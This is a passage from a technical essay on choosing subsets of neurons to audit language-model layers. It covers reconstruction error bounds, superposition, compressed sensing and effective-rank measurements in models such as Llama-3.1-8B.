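Cortinovis and Kressner (2019), in *Low-rank approximation in the Frobenius norm by column and row subset selection*, found that rounding errors can make this algorithm fail. On one 2 × 2 matrix, it chose the wrong column, and the error was more than 8,000 times the guaranteed maximum. Their version computes the averages from singular values, and on three test matrices it stayed within the guaranteed maximum, down to the level of rounding error. They also show that choosing tokens in the same way gives a CUR decomposition whose unsquared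 error is at most √(2k + 2) times the minimum, or about 45 times for k = 1,000.

### Reading more neurons than the target rank

The factor improves quickly if the auditor reads more neurons than the rank of the approximation they are compared with. *Optimal Column-Based Low-Rank Matrix Reconstruction* proves that some r columns have a squared error of at most

(r + 1) / (r + 1 − k) × τₖ,

for any k up to r. With k = 1,000, reading 1,000 neurons gives a factor of 1,001. Reading 1,100 reduces it to 10.9, and reading 1,999 reduces it to 2. Further improvement is expensive, since a factor of 1.1 takes 10,999 neurons, about three quarters of a Llama layer. The paper also shows that this trade-off is close to the best possible, because for some matrices a factor of 1 + ε requires about k/ε columns.

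Volume sampling satisfies this bound on average for every k at once. An auditor who can read only 1,000 neurons can therefore compare them with any smaller number of mixes. For example, 1,000 neurons are always enough to come within a factor of 2 of the best 500 mixes.

### Error in the worst direction

A small total error can still be concentrated in one direction, and the spectral norm measures the largest such concentration. Strong rank-revealing QR, the swapping method of Gu and Eisenstat, guarantees a spectral error of at most

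√(1 + f²k(n − k)) × σₖ₊₁,

where f is the swap threshold, which also limits the coefficients in T. Hong and Pan (1992), in *Rank-revealing QR factorizations and the singular value decomposition*, had already proved that a factor of order √(nk) is always achievable, where an earlier bound grew like 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

For a Llama layer with 14,336 neurons, the factor is about 3,650 when k = 1,000 and f = 1. Setting f = 2 avoids the risk of an exponentially long search but raises the factor to about 7,300.

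The algorithm of Deshpande and Rademacher gives almost the same spectral factor as f = 1. At most n − k singular values contribute to τₖ, and none is larger than σₖ₊₁, so τₖ is at most (n − k)σₖ₊₁². With the factor k + 1, this gives a spectral factor of √((k + 1)(n − k)), which is again about 3,650.

Some dependence on the width of the layer is unavoidable. Deshpande and Rademacher prove that the factor can be of order √n even for k = 1. For example, suppose every neuron has activation 1 on one shared token and a small activation ε on a token of its own. If we keep one neuron, we rebuild each of the others as a near-copy that lacks the ε on its own token and has a false ε on the chosen neuron's token. The total squared error is only about twice the minimum, but the false activations all fall on the same token, where their combined size is ε√n. The minimum spectral error is ε, so in a layer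 of 14,336 neurons the spectral error is about 120 times the minimum.

### Rules that can fail

Pivoted QR has no comparable guarantee. Ipsen and Saibaba quote the known worst-case bound, which allows the smallest singular value of the chosen columns to be smaller than σₖ by a factor of 2ᵏ√(n − k), a number with more than 300 digits when k = 1,000.

Kahan's matrix shows that exponential growth can happen. In a version with 21 neurons and 21 tokens, neuron j has activation sʲ⁻¹ on token j, −0.5 × sⁱ⁻¹ on each earlier token i, and zero on later tokens, with s = √0.75. Every column has length 1, and after each step of pivoted QR the leftovers of the remaining columns have equal length. If ties go to the lower-numbered neuron, the method keeps the first 20 neurons and drops the last, leaving an error of length 0.056. Dropping neuron 1 instead would leave an error of 0.00004, about 1,360 times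 smaller. Each additional neuron multiplies the ratio between these errors by roughly 1.5.

Pivoted QR still gives a very good reconstruction here, with a squared error of only 0.015 percent of the total. The coefficients are a more serious problem. The largest is about 1,100 in absolute value, so a tiny change in one chosen neuron would greatly change the rebuilt neuron. An auditor who uses pivoted QR should therefore check the size of the coefficients as well as the error.

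An example from Cortinovis and Kressner shows that the set with the largest volume can leave a much larger error than other sets. One neuron is slightly more active than the rest and at right angles to them, and the other n − 1 neurons are identical. For k = 1, the set with the largest volume is the neuron with the longest column, so pivoted QR picks the more active neuron. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, this leaves a squared error of 14,335, while picking any of the identical neurons would leave about 1. Volume sampling nearly always picks one of the identical neurons, and its average squared error is about 2.

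The greedy method, which always adds the neuron that reduces the error most, can also fail. Suppose three neurons have activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.0001). The third is the best single choice because it points between the other two, but the best pair is the first two. The greedy method ends with the third and the first, which gives an unsquared error of about 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for the best pair. Cortinovis and Kressner use this example, with a much smaller number in place of 0.01, to show that the ratio between these errors can be arbitrarily large. Here too, both errors are small compared with the total, so the failure would hardly matter to an auditor who wanted to reconstruct 99 percent of the activations.

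No efficient method is likely to avoid every failure. Finding the set of columns with the lowest error is computationally hard, and Deshpande and Rademacher cite a proof that finding the set with the largest volume is NP-hard, even to within a factor that grows exponentially with k. Volume sampling, however, takes only polynomial time.

These hardness results concern the worst case. For a particular layer, an auditor can compute the error of the chosen set and τₖ. If the two are close, no other set of the same size can be much better. If they are far apart, the auditor may not be able to tell whether a better set exists.

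### When the factors are small enough to matter

For 1,000 neurons, the factor k + 1 is 1,001, or about 32 if the error is not squared. Keeping no neurons loses 100 percent of the squared activations, so the guarantee is informative only if the best 1,000 mixes lose less than 0.1 percent.

The table applies the bounds to three invented layers of 14,336 neurons, which differ in how fast their squared singular values fall. The last column uses the bound for reading more neurons than the target rank, and chooses the target rank that gives the strongest result.

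| Squared singular values | Lost by the best 1,000 mixes | Bound for 1,000 neurons, using the factor 1,001 | Bound for 1,000 neurons, compared with fewer mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/i² | 0.057% | 57% | 0.23% |
| Proportional to 1/i | 26% | No information | 53% |
| All equal | 93% | No information | No information |

When the squared singular values fall as 1/i², comparing the neurons with the best 500 mixes turns a nearly useless guarantee into a strong one. When they fall as 1/i, the auditor learns only that the best 1,000 neurons lose between 26 and 53 percent. If all the singular values are equal, the columns are at right angles and have the same length. Every set of 1,000 neurons then does exactly as well as the best mixes but still loses 93 percent. A small ratio to the minimum is therefore useful only if the minimum is also small.

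The spectral guarantee of strong rank-revealing QR is useful only if the singular values decline even faster. In the 1/i² layer, σ₁₀₀₁ is about a thousandth of σ₁, so the guarantee's factor of 3,650 allows a worst-direction error of up to about 3.65σ₁, which is larger than the error of σ₁ from keeping no neurons.

### A guarantee about log-volume

Ipsen and Saibaba (2026) prove a bound for pivoted QR that does not grow exponentially, but it applies to the logarithm of the volume, not the reconstruction error. Adding a neuron increases the log-volume by the logarithm of its leftover length. That length can only shrink as the set grows, so each neuron adds less to a large set than it would to a smaller one. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and greedy searches on them have well-known guarantees. If every singular value is at least 1, pivoted QR reaches at least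 63 percent of the maximum log-volume, and swapping with f = 1 reaches at least 50 percent.

A small difference in log-volume can be a large difference in volume. Suppose the best set of 1,000 neurons has a volume of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, or an average leftover length of 10 per neuron. A log-volume 37 percent below the maximum means an average of about 4.3. This is still much better than the older bound the paper also quotes, which guarantees that pivoted QR reaches at least 1/k! of the maximum volume. For 1,000 neurons, that bound allows the average to fall to 0.027.

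The percentages also depend on the units. Multiplying all activations by 10 does not change which neurons pivoted QR chooses, but it changes every log-volume. Ipsen and Saibaba handle this by dividing by the smallest singular value, which weakens the guarantee when that value is small. If that value is 0.001 in the example above, the bound allows the average leftover to be about 30 times shorter than in the best set. If some neuron is an exact combination of others, as n3 is in the four-neuron example, the smallest singular value is zero and this version of the theorem does not apply. The paper covers such matrices by adding a little random noise, which adds terms to the bound. The guarantee is therefore weakest for layers with redundant neurons, where auditing a subset is most attractive.

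Ipsen and Saibaba suggest that the comparison of 37 percent with 50 percent helps explain why pivoted QR works so well in practice. But these are worst-case limits, not measurements of typical performance. A swapping search that starts from the pivoted QR set can only increase the volume, so the 37 percent limit also holds for the set it finds.

The result also doesn't guarantee a small reconstruction error. For k = 1, pivoted QR always finds the largest possible volume, so its log-volume error is zero. But in an example with one odd neuron and 14,335 identical ones, its reconstruction error is more than 14,000 times the minimum.

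Their analysis is more useful for estimating how long swapping takes. If the search starts from pivoted QR, it makes at most (k/e) × log_f κ swaps, where e is about 2.718 and κ is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. For a layer of 14,336 neurons, this limit is lower than the older one of k log_f √n if κ is below about 450,000.

### Guarantees about the coefficients

Other recent theorems limit how much rebuilding can amplify errors. They apply when k columns are chosen from a matrix X with m rows and many more columns, where k is at least m. The full activation matrix of a layer usually has more rows than columns, so the theorems do not apply to it directly. But an auditor can take X to be the weights of the top m mixes of neurons, with one row per mix and one column per neuron, and then try to choose neurons from which those mixes can be recovered stably.

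The theorem in Kozyrev and Osinsky (2025), in *Subset selection for matrices in spectral norm*, limits the pseudoinverse of the chosen columns. When the rows of X are at right angles and have length 1, as they are here, the bound is

‖X_S⁺‖² ≤ n / (√k − √(m − 1))²,

where X_S holds the chosen columns. For 1,000 neurons and the top 500 mixes of a Llama layer, the right side is about 166.

This bounds the reconstruction error. The chosen neurons can reproduce the contribution of the top 500 mixes exactly, so the only error comes from the remaining directions. Reconstruction amplifies that part by at most √166, or about 13, so the spectral error is at most 13σ₅₀₁. In the 1/i² layer, this bound is 2.6 percent of σ₁, compared with more than 100 percent for strong rank-revealing QR.

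At this scale, an earlier algorithm in the paper's comparison has a tighter bound than the new one, 158 instead of 166, but with ordinary matrix multiplication it takes on the order of m times as many operations. The new bound is the best of those compared only when k is larger than m + 3 and no larger than n/m − 1. With 14,336 neurons and m = 500, no value of k satisfies both conditions. The paper also shows that no algorithm can guarantee a bound below (n − m + 1)/(k − m + 1), about 28 here, for all matrices, so there may be room for improvement.

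Kozyrev and Osinsky (2026), in *Subset selection for matrices by volume sampling*, bound the total squared size of the coefficients that rebuild every column of X. Their deterministic algorithm guarantees a total of at most

m(n − m + 1) / (k − m + 1).

The bound on the coefficients is much lower when the auditor reads more neurons than there are mixes. If the auditor chooses 1,000 neurons to recover 1,000 mixes, the bound allows the coefficients an average squared size of 930 per rebuilt neuron. With 1,000 neurons and 500 mixes, it allows 0.96. Smaller coefficients make the rebuilt activations less sensitive to noise in the chosen neurons, but they don't measure how much activity lies outside the 500 mixes.

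The algorithm's main advantage is speed. Its running time is linear in n, while earlier methods with the same guarantee took time at least quadratic in n when k was much smaller than n. *Subset selection for matrices by column exchange* (Osinsky and Kozyrev, 2026) similarly makes swapping faster for very wide matrices without weakening its bounds, and proves a new limit on the number of swaps. These results reduce the computation needed to choose neurons for an audit, but they do not change what an auditor could conclude about the neurons from a low error.

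### Meaning and new inputs

None of these theorems depends on what a column means. The factors for reconstruction error depend only on the dimensions of the matrix, the number of columns chosen and, for swapping, the threshold f. The minimum error depends only on the singular values. Rotating the layer, so that every column becomes a mix of neurons, changes none of these quantities. The guarantees are therefore the same for 1,000 arbitrary mixes as for 1,000 neurons, even if people can interpret the neurons but not the mixes.

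The guarantees also cover only the tokens in the calibration set. Suppose we had left the third token out of the four-neuron example. Neuron n4 would then have a column of zeros, the best rank-2 error would be zero, and {n1, n2} would reconstruct the table perfectly, with both coefficients for n4 equal to zero. When the third token appeared later, n4 would become active, but the reconstruction would still predict zero for n4.

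## What superposition does to a column subset

### Activations as sums of features

The reconstruction guarantees are the same for arbitrary mixes as for neurons, so they give no information about how the chosen neurons relate to what the layer represents. For that we need a model of where the activations come from. The usual one treats each token's activations as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of that feature in the token. For all tokens at once, this gives

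A = SF.

S holds the strengths, with one row per token and one column per feature. Most of its entries are zero because a piece of text has only a few of the properties that a model can represent. Each row of F is the direction of one feature, and each column corresponds to one neuron.

The table of cities, numbers and arsenic fits this model exactly. The direction for cities is (1, 0, 1, 0), the one for numbers is (0, 1, 1, 0), and the one for poisons is (0, 0, 0, 1). "Paris" has strength 2 for cities and 0 for the others.

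Real networks fit the model only approximately. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sum of an image model's representations of an elephant and of a pink ball resembled its representation of a picture showing both. Ten further examples supported the result, which did not hold for raw pixels. This is evidence that features add up, but it comes from representations of whole images, not hidden MLP neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions concepts that span several dimensions or vary along curves, so one direction per feature is a simplification.

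Keeping only the neurons in J leaves A_J = SF_J. Every feature still has a row in F_J, but that row has only k coordinates. A feature can become unreadable in two ways. With neurons 1 and 2, the row for poisons becomes (0, 0), so the feature has no effect on A_J. With neuron 3 alone, the rows for cities and numbers are both (1), so A_J can't distinguish the two features.

The reconstruction error is now S(F − F_J T). In this section we first subtract each neuron's average activation, which amounts to letting the reconstruction add a constant. If the features vary independently, each with variance σ², the average squared error per token is

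σ² ‖F − F_J T‖².

Selecting neurons by their activations is therefore equivalent to selecting columns of F. Feature sparsity affects only the factor σ², so linear reconstruction cannot benefit from it.

### One neuron for each feature

The easiest layer to read would have independent features and one neuron for each. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such a representation basis-aligned in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each column of A is a single feature multiplied by a constant. Because the features are independent, the other columns don't help predict it, and the best linear guess for an unchosen neuron is its average. The error is the sum of the variances of the unchosen neurons. If all n neurons have equal variance, any k of them capture k/n of the total variance, and no k linear combinations of neurons capture more.

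So in the layer where reading neurons would work best, column subset selection does not reduce the number of neurons to audit. Good compression needs redundancy, and aligning neurons with features does not provide it. Redundancy can come from having fewer features than neurons. If a layer of 14,336 neurons represents only 1,000 features, A has rank at most 1,000, and some set of 1,000 neurons reconstructs the rest exactly, however the features are spread over them. Redundancy can also come from correlated features. If two features nearly always occur together, the neuron for one predicts the neuron for the other.

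Features can depend strongly on each other without making neurons redundant in this sense. Suppose each token has exactly one of 20 aligned features, at strength 1. If you know which neuron is active, you know the values of all 20. But a linear reconstruction can leave out only one of the 20 neurons, because it equals 1 minus the sum of the other 19. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) argues that such mutually exclusive groups are common in language. For example, if the previous token is "the", it cannot be any other token.

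### More features than neurons

Elhage and colleagues introduced a toy model that shows how a network can come to represent more features than it has dimensions. The network receives a list x of feature strengths, compresses it to a shorter list Wx, and tries to restore the original as

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where training sets the weights W and the constants b. In one experiment, the researchers gave it five features of varying importance and only two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as the best two mixes would. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The price is interference, since an active feature also produces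 a small reading for the features whose directions overlap with its own. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear how far results from such small networks generalise to real ones.

To see what this does to column subset selection, suppose that a layer of n neurons has m independent features of equal variance, with m larger than n, and that each direction has length 1. Suppose also that the directions form a tight frame, which Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, define by a condition equivalent to

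FᵀF = (m/n) I.

The features are spread evenly, so every direction in activation space has the same variance. The neurons' covariance matrix, σ²FᵀF, equals σ²(m/n) I. Its off-diagonal entries are zero, so the neurons are uncorrelated, and its diagonal entries are equal, so they all have the same variance. Any k neurons therefore capture exactly k/n of the total variance. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, any 410 capture about 10 percent. The best 410 linear combinations of neurons capture no more, because all the singular values of the centred matrix are equal.

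A network has some reason to arrange its features like this. The total squared overlap between different directions is the sum of the squared entries of FFᵀ, minus m for its diagonal. FFᵀ has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to m, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to m/n. The total overlap is therefore at least

m²/n − m = m(m − n)/n,

and Shi and colleagues note that only tight frames reach this minimum. With 40,960 features in 4,096 neurons, a typical pair of directions would have an overlap of only about 0.015. But equal eigenvalues also mean equal singular values for A. The arrangement with the least interference is thus the one in which no neuron helps to reconstruct another.

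The result doesn't depend on a perfect frame. If the 40,960 directions are random, 410 arbitrary neurons capture about 11 percent of the variance, and the best 410 mixes capture at most about 17 percent. Unequal features matter more, because if a few are much stronger or more frequent than the rest, the singular values fall faster and a subset can capture much more of the variance, mainly by reconstructing those few.

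Two neurons are enough to show that, with equal variances, the aligned layer and the superposed layer have exactly the same error. The table gives three layers, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the strengths of independent features with equal variance. The second layer uses an example from Shi and colleagues, in which a 45-degree rotation makes both neurons polysemantic without superposition.

| Layer | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Variance lost by keeping one neuron |
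|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | x₁ | x₂ | Half |
| Rotated | 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂ | 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂ | Half |
| Superposed | x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃ | 0.87x₂ − 0.87x₃ | Half |

An auditor who measures a loss of half the variance cannot tell which of these layers they have. More generally, an auditor cannot tell from the error whether the neurons are easy or hard to read.

Activations in a ReLU layer are never negative. If each feature sometimes occurs alone, every entry of F must therefore be zero or positive, and any two neurons that share an independent feature are positively correlated. Uncorrelated neurons share no features, but each can still respond to ten unrelated features of its own. If their variances are equal, any k of the n neurons again capture k/n of the total variance. If each feature instead activates a random 5 percent of the neurons with equal weight, the correlations create one shared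 direction that accounts for only about 5 percent of the variance. Llama's hidden activations can be negative, so an evenly spread frame is possible there.

### Three features in two neurons

Perfect reconstruction doesn't reveal the features either. The superposed layer in the table has three directions at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same directions to represent the colours red, green and blue in two dimensions. If each colour is either absent or present at strength 1, some of the possible activations are:

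| Colours present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Red, green and blue | 0 | 0 |

Keeping both neurons gives zero error, but neither neuron represents a single colour. Neuron 1 is red minus half of green minus half of blue, while neuron 2 does not respond to red and responds to green and blue with opposite signs. An auditor who looks at the text with the highest activations would probably label neuron 1 "red". That label is a reasonable start, but the neuron's activation is 0 when all three colours are present.

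Labels of this kind become less useful as the number of neurons grows. In a layer of 4,096 neurons where the feature directions have length 1 and are evenly spread, a feature typically changes a neuron's activation by only 1/64 of the feature's strength. A neuron's highest activations may then come from several features that happen to occur together.

The reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer these two neurons to other units. Adding the two columns gives one new unit and subtracting them gives another, and this new pair reconstructs the table just as well. In general, for any invertible matrix M,

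A_J T = (A_J M)(M⁻¹T).

The columns of A_J M are mixes of the chosen neurons, and M⁻¹T holds the coefficients that undo the mixing, so the mixes give the same error as the neurons themselves. A low error is therefore evidence about the subspace the chosen neurons span, but not about which units within it are meaningful. Column subset selection returns specific neurons only because neurons are its only candidates.

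Keeping every neuron does not solve the problem either. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network captures its behaviour perfectly accurately, but is longer than necessary and uses polysemantic components.

Assuming that each token has few active features can settle which units are right. If each token contains only one colour, for example, all the activations lie on three rays from the origin. Describing them by the three colour directions takes one nonzero number per token, while describing them by neurons takes two for green and for blue. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a general version of this. Suppose that each token has at most s active features, that different combinations of strengths always produce different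 activations, and that the data include enough varied examples. Then any other description that is equally sparse and uses the same number of directions must use the same directions, apart from their order and scale.

This is the assumption behind sparse autoencoders, although Shi and colleagues review theoretical cases in which even an optimally trained one recovers the wrong directions. None of the column selection methods rewards sparse descriptions. They select one small set of columns that works for all tokens, whereas a sparse description can use a different small set of features for each token.

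### What sparsity could recover

The 410 neurons lose 90 percent of the variance under linear reconstruction, but a nonlinear method might still recover the missing information from them. Compressed sensing is the field of signal processing that studies this possibility. Its main result is that one can often recover a sparse signal from far fewer measurements than the signal has entries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes superposition as arguably the same idea applied to neural networks.

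The colour example shows why sparsity helps. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) produce the same activations, (1/3, 0), so nobody can tell from the two neurons which colour is present. But if at most two of the three strengths can be nonzero, salmon is impossible, so the colour must be dark red. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that under this limit, every pair of activations corresponds to exactly one colour.

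A slightly larger example shows how a subset of neurons can determine the others. It has five features in four neurons, with these directions:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0.31 | 0.95 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| c | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0.31 | −0.95 |
| d | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| e | 0.31 | −0.95 | −0.81 | −0.59 |

Suppose each token has at most one feature, with a positive strength, and the five features are equally frequent and equally strong. The four neurons are then uncorrelated and have equal variance, so linear reconstruction from any two of them loses exactly half of the variance. But nonlinear reconstruction from neurons 1 and 2 can be perfect, because the five features point in different directions in those neurons, toward the corners of a pentagon. For example, if neurons 1 and 2 have activations of −1.62 and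 1.18, the token must have feature c at strength 2, so neurons 3 and 4 must be at 0.62 and −1.90.

Neurons 1 and 3 also lose half of the variance, but they are a much worse choice. On those two neurons, features b and e have the same direction, and so do c and d, so no method can separate b from e or c from d. The linear error is the same for both pairs of neurons, so it can't be used to identify the pair that allows decoding.

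For larger layers, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) restates the classical theorem that if at most s of m features are active at once, on the order of s × log(m/s) suitable coordinates are enough to recover all the strengths exactly. Of all the sets of strengths that would produce the observed activations, the method picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With 20 active features out of 40,960, s × log(m/s) is about 150, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. In *Sparsity and Incoherence in Compressive Sampling* (2006), Candès and Romberg ran experiments on signals with 512 possible components. They recovered 50 nonzero components from 100 measurements in all of 1,000 trials, and 15 from 49. By these standards, 410 neurons could be plenty.

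Linear readouts are far more limited. If the features are uncorrelated, the shares of each feature's variance that a linear readout of k neurons can explain sum to at most k. Shi and colleagues prove an equivalent bound for a whole layer. With 40,960 features, the 4,096 neurons can explain at most 10 percent of a feature's variance on average, and 410 of them can explain at most about 1 percent.

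A nonlinear readout can exceed this limit. Huang and Hahn trained a version of the toy model with 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. A linear readout could explain at most about 31 percent of the feature variance, but the trained ReLU readout explained 94 percent. The network also placed the two groups in perpendicular subspaces.

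One reason for the gap is that linear readouts make small errors on many inactive features. Suppose 20 of 40,960 features are active at strength 1, feature directions are random, and we estimate each feature's strength by projecting the activations onto its direction. With all 4,096 neurons, a typical estimate is off by about 0.07. The squared errors across all features total about 200, ten times the total squared strength of the active features, but a cutoff of 0.5 would still separate active from inactive features almost perfectly. With 410 neurons, the typical error rises to 0.22, and roughly 480 inactive features would pass the cutoff along with nearly all of the 20 active ones.

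Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a bound for this kind of readout with random directions. Without noise and using all 4,096 neurons, the bound guarantees with 99 percent probability that every estimate is within 0.5 of the true strength for up to 32 active features. With 410 neurons, it guarantees this for only up to 3. These figures are for typical combinations of features. Garg and colleagues show that a linear readout that must work for every combination needs a number of neurons nearly proportional to s², and that adding a constant and a nonlinear function to each readout does not help much.

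This limit also applies to standard sparse autoencoders, whose encoders, as Vompa points out, are linear readouts followed by a simple nonlinear step. An auditor who trained one on the 410 chosen neurons would not get the full benefit of compressed sensing. The model's down-projection is also linear, so even if the chosen neurons determine all the others, giving them new outgoing weights can restore only what a linear reconstruction would. A subset could therefore contain all of a layer's information without preserving the model's behaviour.

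### Whether neurons make suitable measurements

The theorem requires suitable coordinates, and neurons may not be suitable. The features have to be spread out over the things one measures. Candès and Romberg study the case with as many features as possible measurements and perpendicular feature directions, and show that the number of random measurements needed is on the order of

μ² × s × log n.

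Here μ² is 1 if every feature contributes equally to all n possible measurements, and n if some feature affects only one of them. In the second case, the formula requires at least as many measurements as there are neurons, because a feature that affects only one neuron leaves no trace in the data unless we record that neuron. Candès and Plan (2010), in *A Probabilistic and RIPless Theory of Compressed Sensing*, call measuring one random entry at a time "a lousy acquisition protocol". With 4,096 aligned neurons, finding a single active feature this way would take on the order of 34,000 random draws, many of them repeats.

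The reply therefore works best when each feature is spread over thousands of neurons. A small subset may then determine the whole layer, but the auditor benefits least in this case because none of the chosen neurons means much alone. If each neuron represents one feature, the chosen neurons are readable but contain no information about the others. Between these extremes, suppose that each of 40,960 features affects 50 of the 4,096 neurons. A random tenth of the neurons would entirely miss about 210 features, or 0.5 percent. If each feature affects only 10 neurons, the subset would miss about 35 percent.

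Superposition also violates the isotropy condition in Candès and Plan's theorem, which requires the possible measurements to be, on average, equally sensitive to every combination of features. When features outnumber neurons, some combinations, such as red, green and blue at equal strength, have no effect on any neuron. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to the neurons of a superposed layer.

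A different condition, restricted isometry, could still hold. It requires that, for every sparse combination of features, the squared size of the activations on the chosen neurons is close, after rescaling, to the squared size of the feature strengths. Random directions meet this condition with high probability if there are enough neurons. For a trained network, the condition would have to be checked for every sparse combination, which is infeasible in a large layer. Choosing the neurons with pivoted QR or another selection method does not guarantee it.

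Real activations also contain noise, meaning parts that no sparse combination of features explains. In Candès and Plan's bound, the error due to noise grows as the square root of s × log(m)/k, where k is the number of measurements. If the bound applied in both cases, recording a tenth of the neurons would make this error about three times larger than recording all of them.

Above all, the decoder needs to know the feature directions. Gleichman and Eldar (2010), in *Blind Compressed Sensing*, proved that if signals are sparse in an unknown basis, incomplete measurements never determine the full signals, however many signals one measures, unless the basis is further restricted. An auditor therefore cannot determine the other neurons' activity from recordings of the chosen neurons alone. Aghagolzadeh and Radha (2015), in *New Guarantees for Blind Compressed Sensing*, later gave conditions for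 recovery with more features than dimensions, but those conditions rely on a measurement scheme designed for the purpose.

Recovering only the feature strengths is less demanding. Hillar and Sommer's theorem also applies to a subset of neurons if different sparse combinations of features still produce different activations on it. An auditor could then, in principle, learn how strongly each feature is present in each token without recording the other neurons. But with random examples, the guarantee requires (s + 1) times the number of ways to choose s active features out of m, which is more than 10⁷⁵ tokens for 20 active features out of 40,960. Gleichman and Eldar cite earlier work in which far fewer examples were enough in practice.

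In a language model, the directions are easier to learn from recordings of all the neurons, which are available whenever the model runs. But an auditor who has learned them can examine the features directly and has little reason to read a subset of neurons.

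## How much redundancy real layers have

In theory, a layer's neurons can be anything from near-copies of each other to uncorrelated, so we have to measure redundancy in trained networks. The singular values of a layer's activations give a lower bound on the reconstruction error, because no k neurons can reconstruct the layer better than the best k linear combinations of its neurons. Random subsets give a baseline, because a selection rule is useful only if it beats them.

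### Effective rank

Effective rank summarises all the singular values in one number. We divide each singular value by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then take the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is r. In the table of cities, numbers and arsenic, the singular values 4.47, 2.45 and 1 make up 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13 of their sum, so the effective rank is 2.58, slightly below the ordinary rank of 3.

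A layer can have a high effective rank even when some directions hold much more variance than others. The formula uses singular values, while variance depends on their squares, so weak directions count more toward effective rank than toward variance. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and its squared singular values fall as 1/i^0.7. Its effective rank is about 3,700, or 90 percent of the maximum. Yet the best 410 mixes, a tenth of the total, hold about 46 percent of the variance, and reaching 90 percent takes about 2,960.

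Another common measure is the participation ratio. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) defines it for hidden activations as

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the singular directions. For the same invented layer it is only about 470. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025), a study of how fully MLP layers use their width, reports both kinds of measure, because the participation ratio mostly counts dominant directions while an entropy-based rank responds to the long tail of weak ones. A statement that a layer "uses" 90 percent or 11 percent of its dimensions therefore means little until we know which measure it refers to.

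### Measurements in language models

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured effective rank in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded 10 million activation vectors each from the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, and subtracted the average. The effective rank was about 60 percent of the 4,096 dimensions for the attention outputs and about 90 percent for the other two. Sampling error is negligible, since five separate samples of 10 million tokens gave an average effective rank of 2,523 for the attention outputs, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

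Results for other models vary more. The table shows their effective ranks at a middle layer, converted to percentages of each model's full dimension.

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English text | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160m, mixed English text | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8b, mixed English text | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English text | 44% | 58% | 39% |
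| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, computer code | 59% | 85% | 49% |

Wang and colleagues describe attention outputs as consistently having the lowest rank, but the residual stream has a lower rank in Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen3-8B on code. The choice of text can also matter a great deal. Between the two rows for Qwen3-8B, the residual stream falls from 77 to 49 percent while the MLP output hardly changes. An auditor should therefore measure rank on the model and kind of text being audited instead of assuming Llama's figures apply.

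The low rank of attention outputs comes largely from the matrix that combines the attention heads' results and writes them to the residual stream. This low rank affects sparse autoencoders trained on these outputs. When Wang and colleagues trained one with a million features, 87 percent of the features never became active. They cut this to below 1 percent by initializing the features in the subspace that the activations occupy and using a different optimizer.

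To connect rank with behaviour, the same study kept only the top singular directions at one site, ran the rest of the model, and measured how well it predicted text. The score is the fraction of loss recovered:

(loss with the site zeroed − loss with the top directions kept) / (loss with the site zeroed − original loss).

Recovering 99 percent took 39.1 percent of the directions for attention outputs, 95.3 percent for MLP outputs and 96.9 percent for the residual stream.

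### From directions to neurons

The result for MLP outputs also limits how well a subset of hidden neurons can reconstruct the output. If we keep k of the 14,336 hidden neurons in a Llama layer and give them new outgoing weights, the layer's output has rank at most k, apart from a constant. Its squared error is therefore at least that of keeping the output's top k singular directions. The 95.3 percent threshold corresponds to about 3,900 directions, and that many neurons would be 27 percent of the layer. Any smaller subset reconstructs the MLP output less accurately than the approximation that Wang and colleagues needed for 99 percent recovery. A subset of 717 neurons, or 5 percent, can reproduce variation in at most 717 of the output's 4,096 dimensions.

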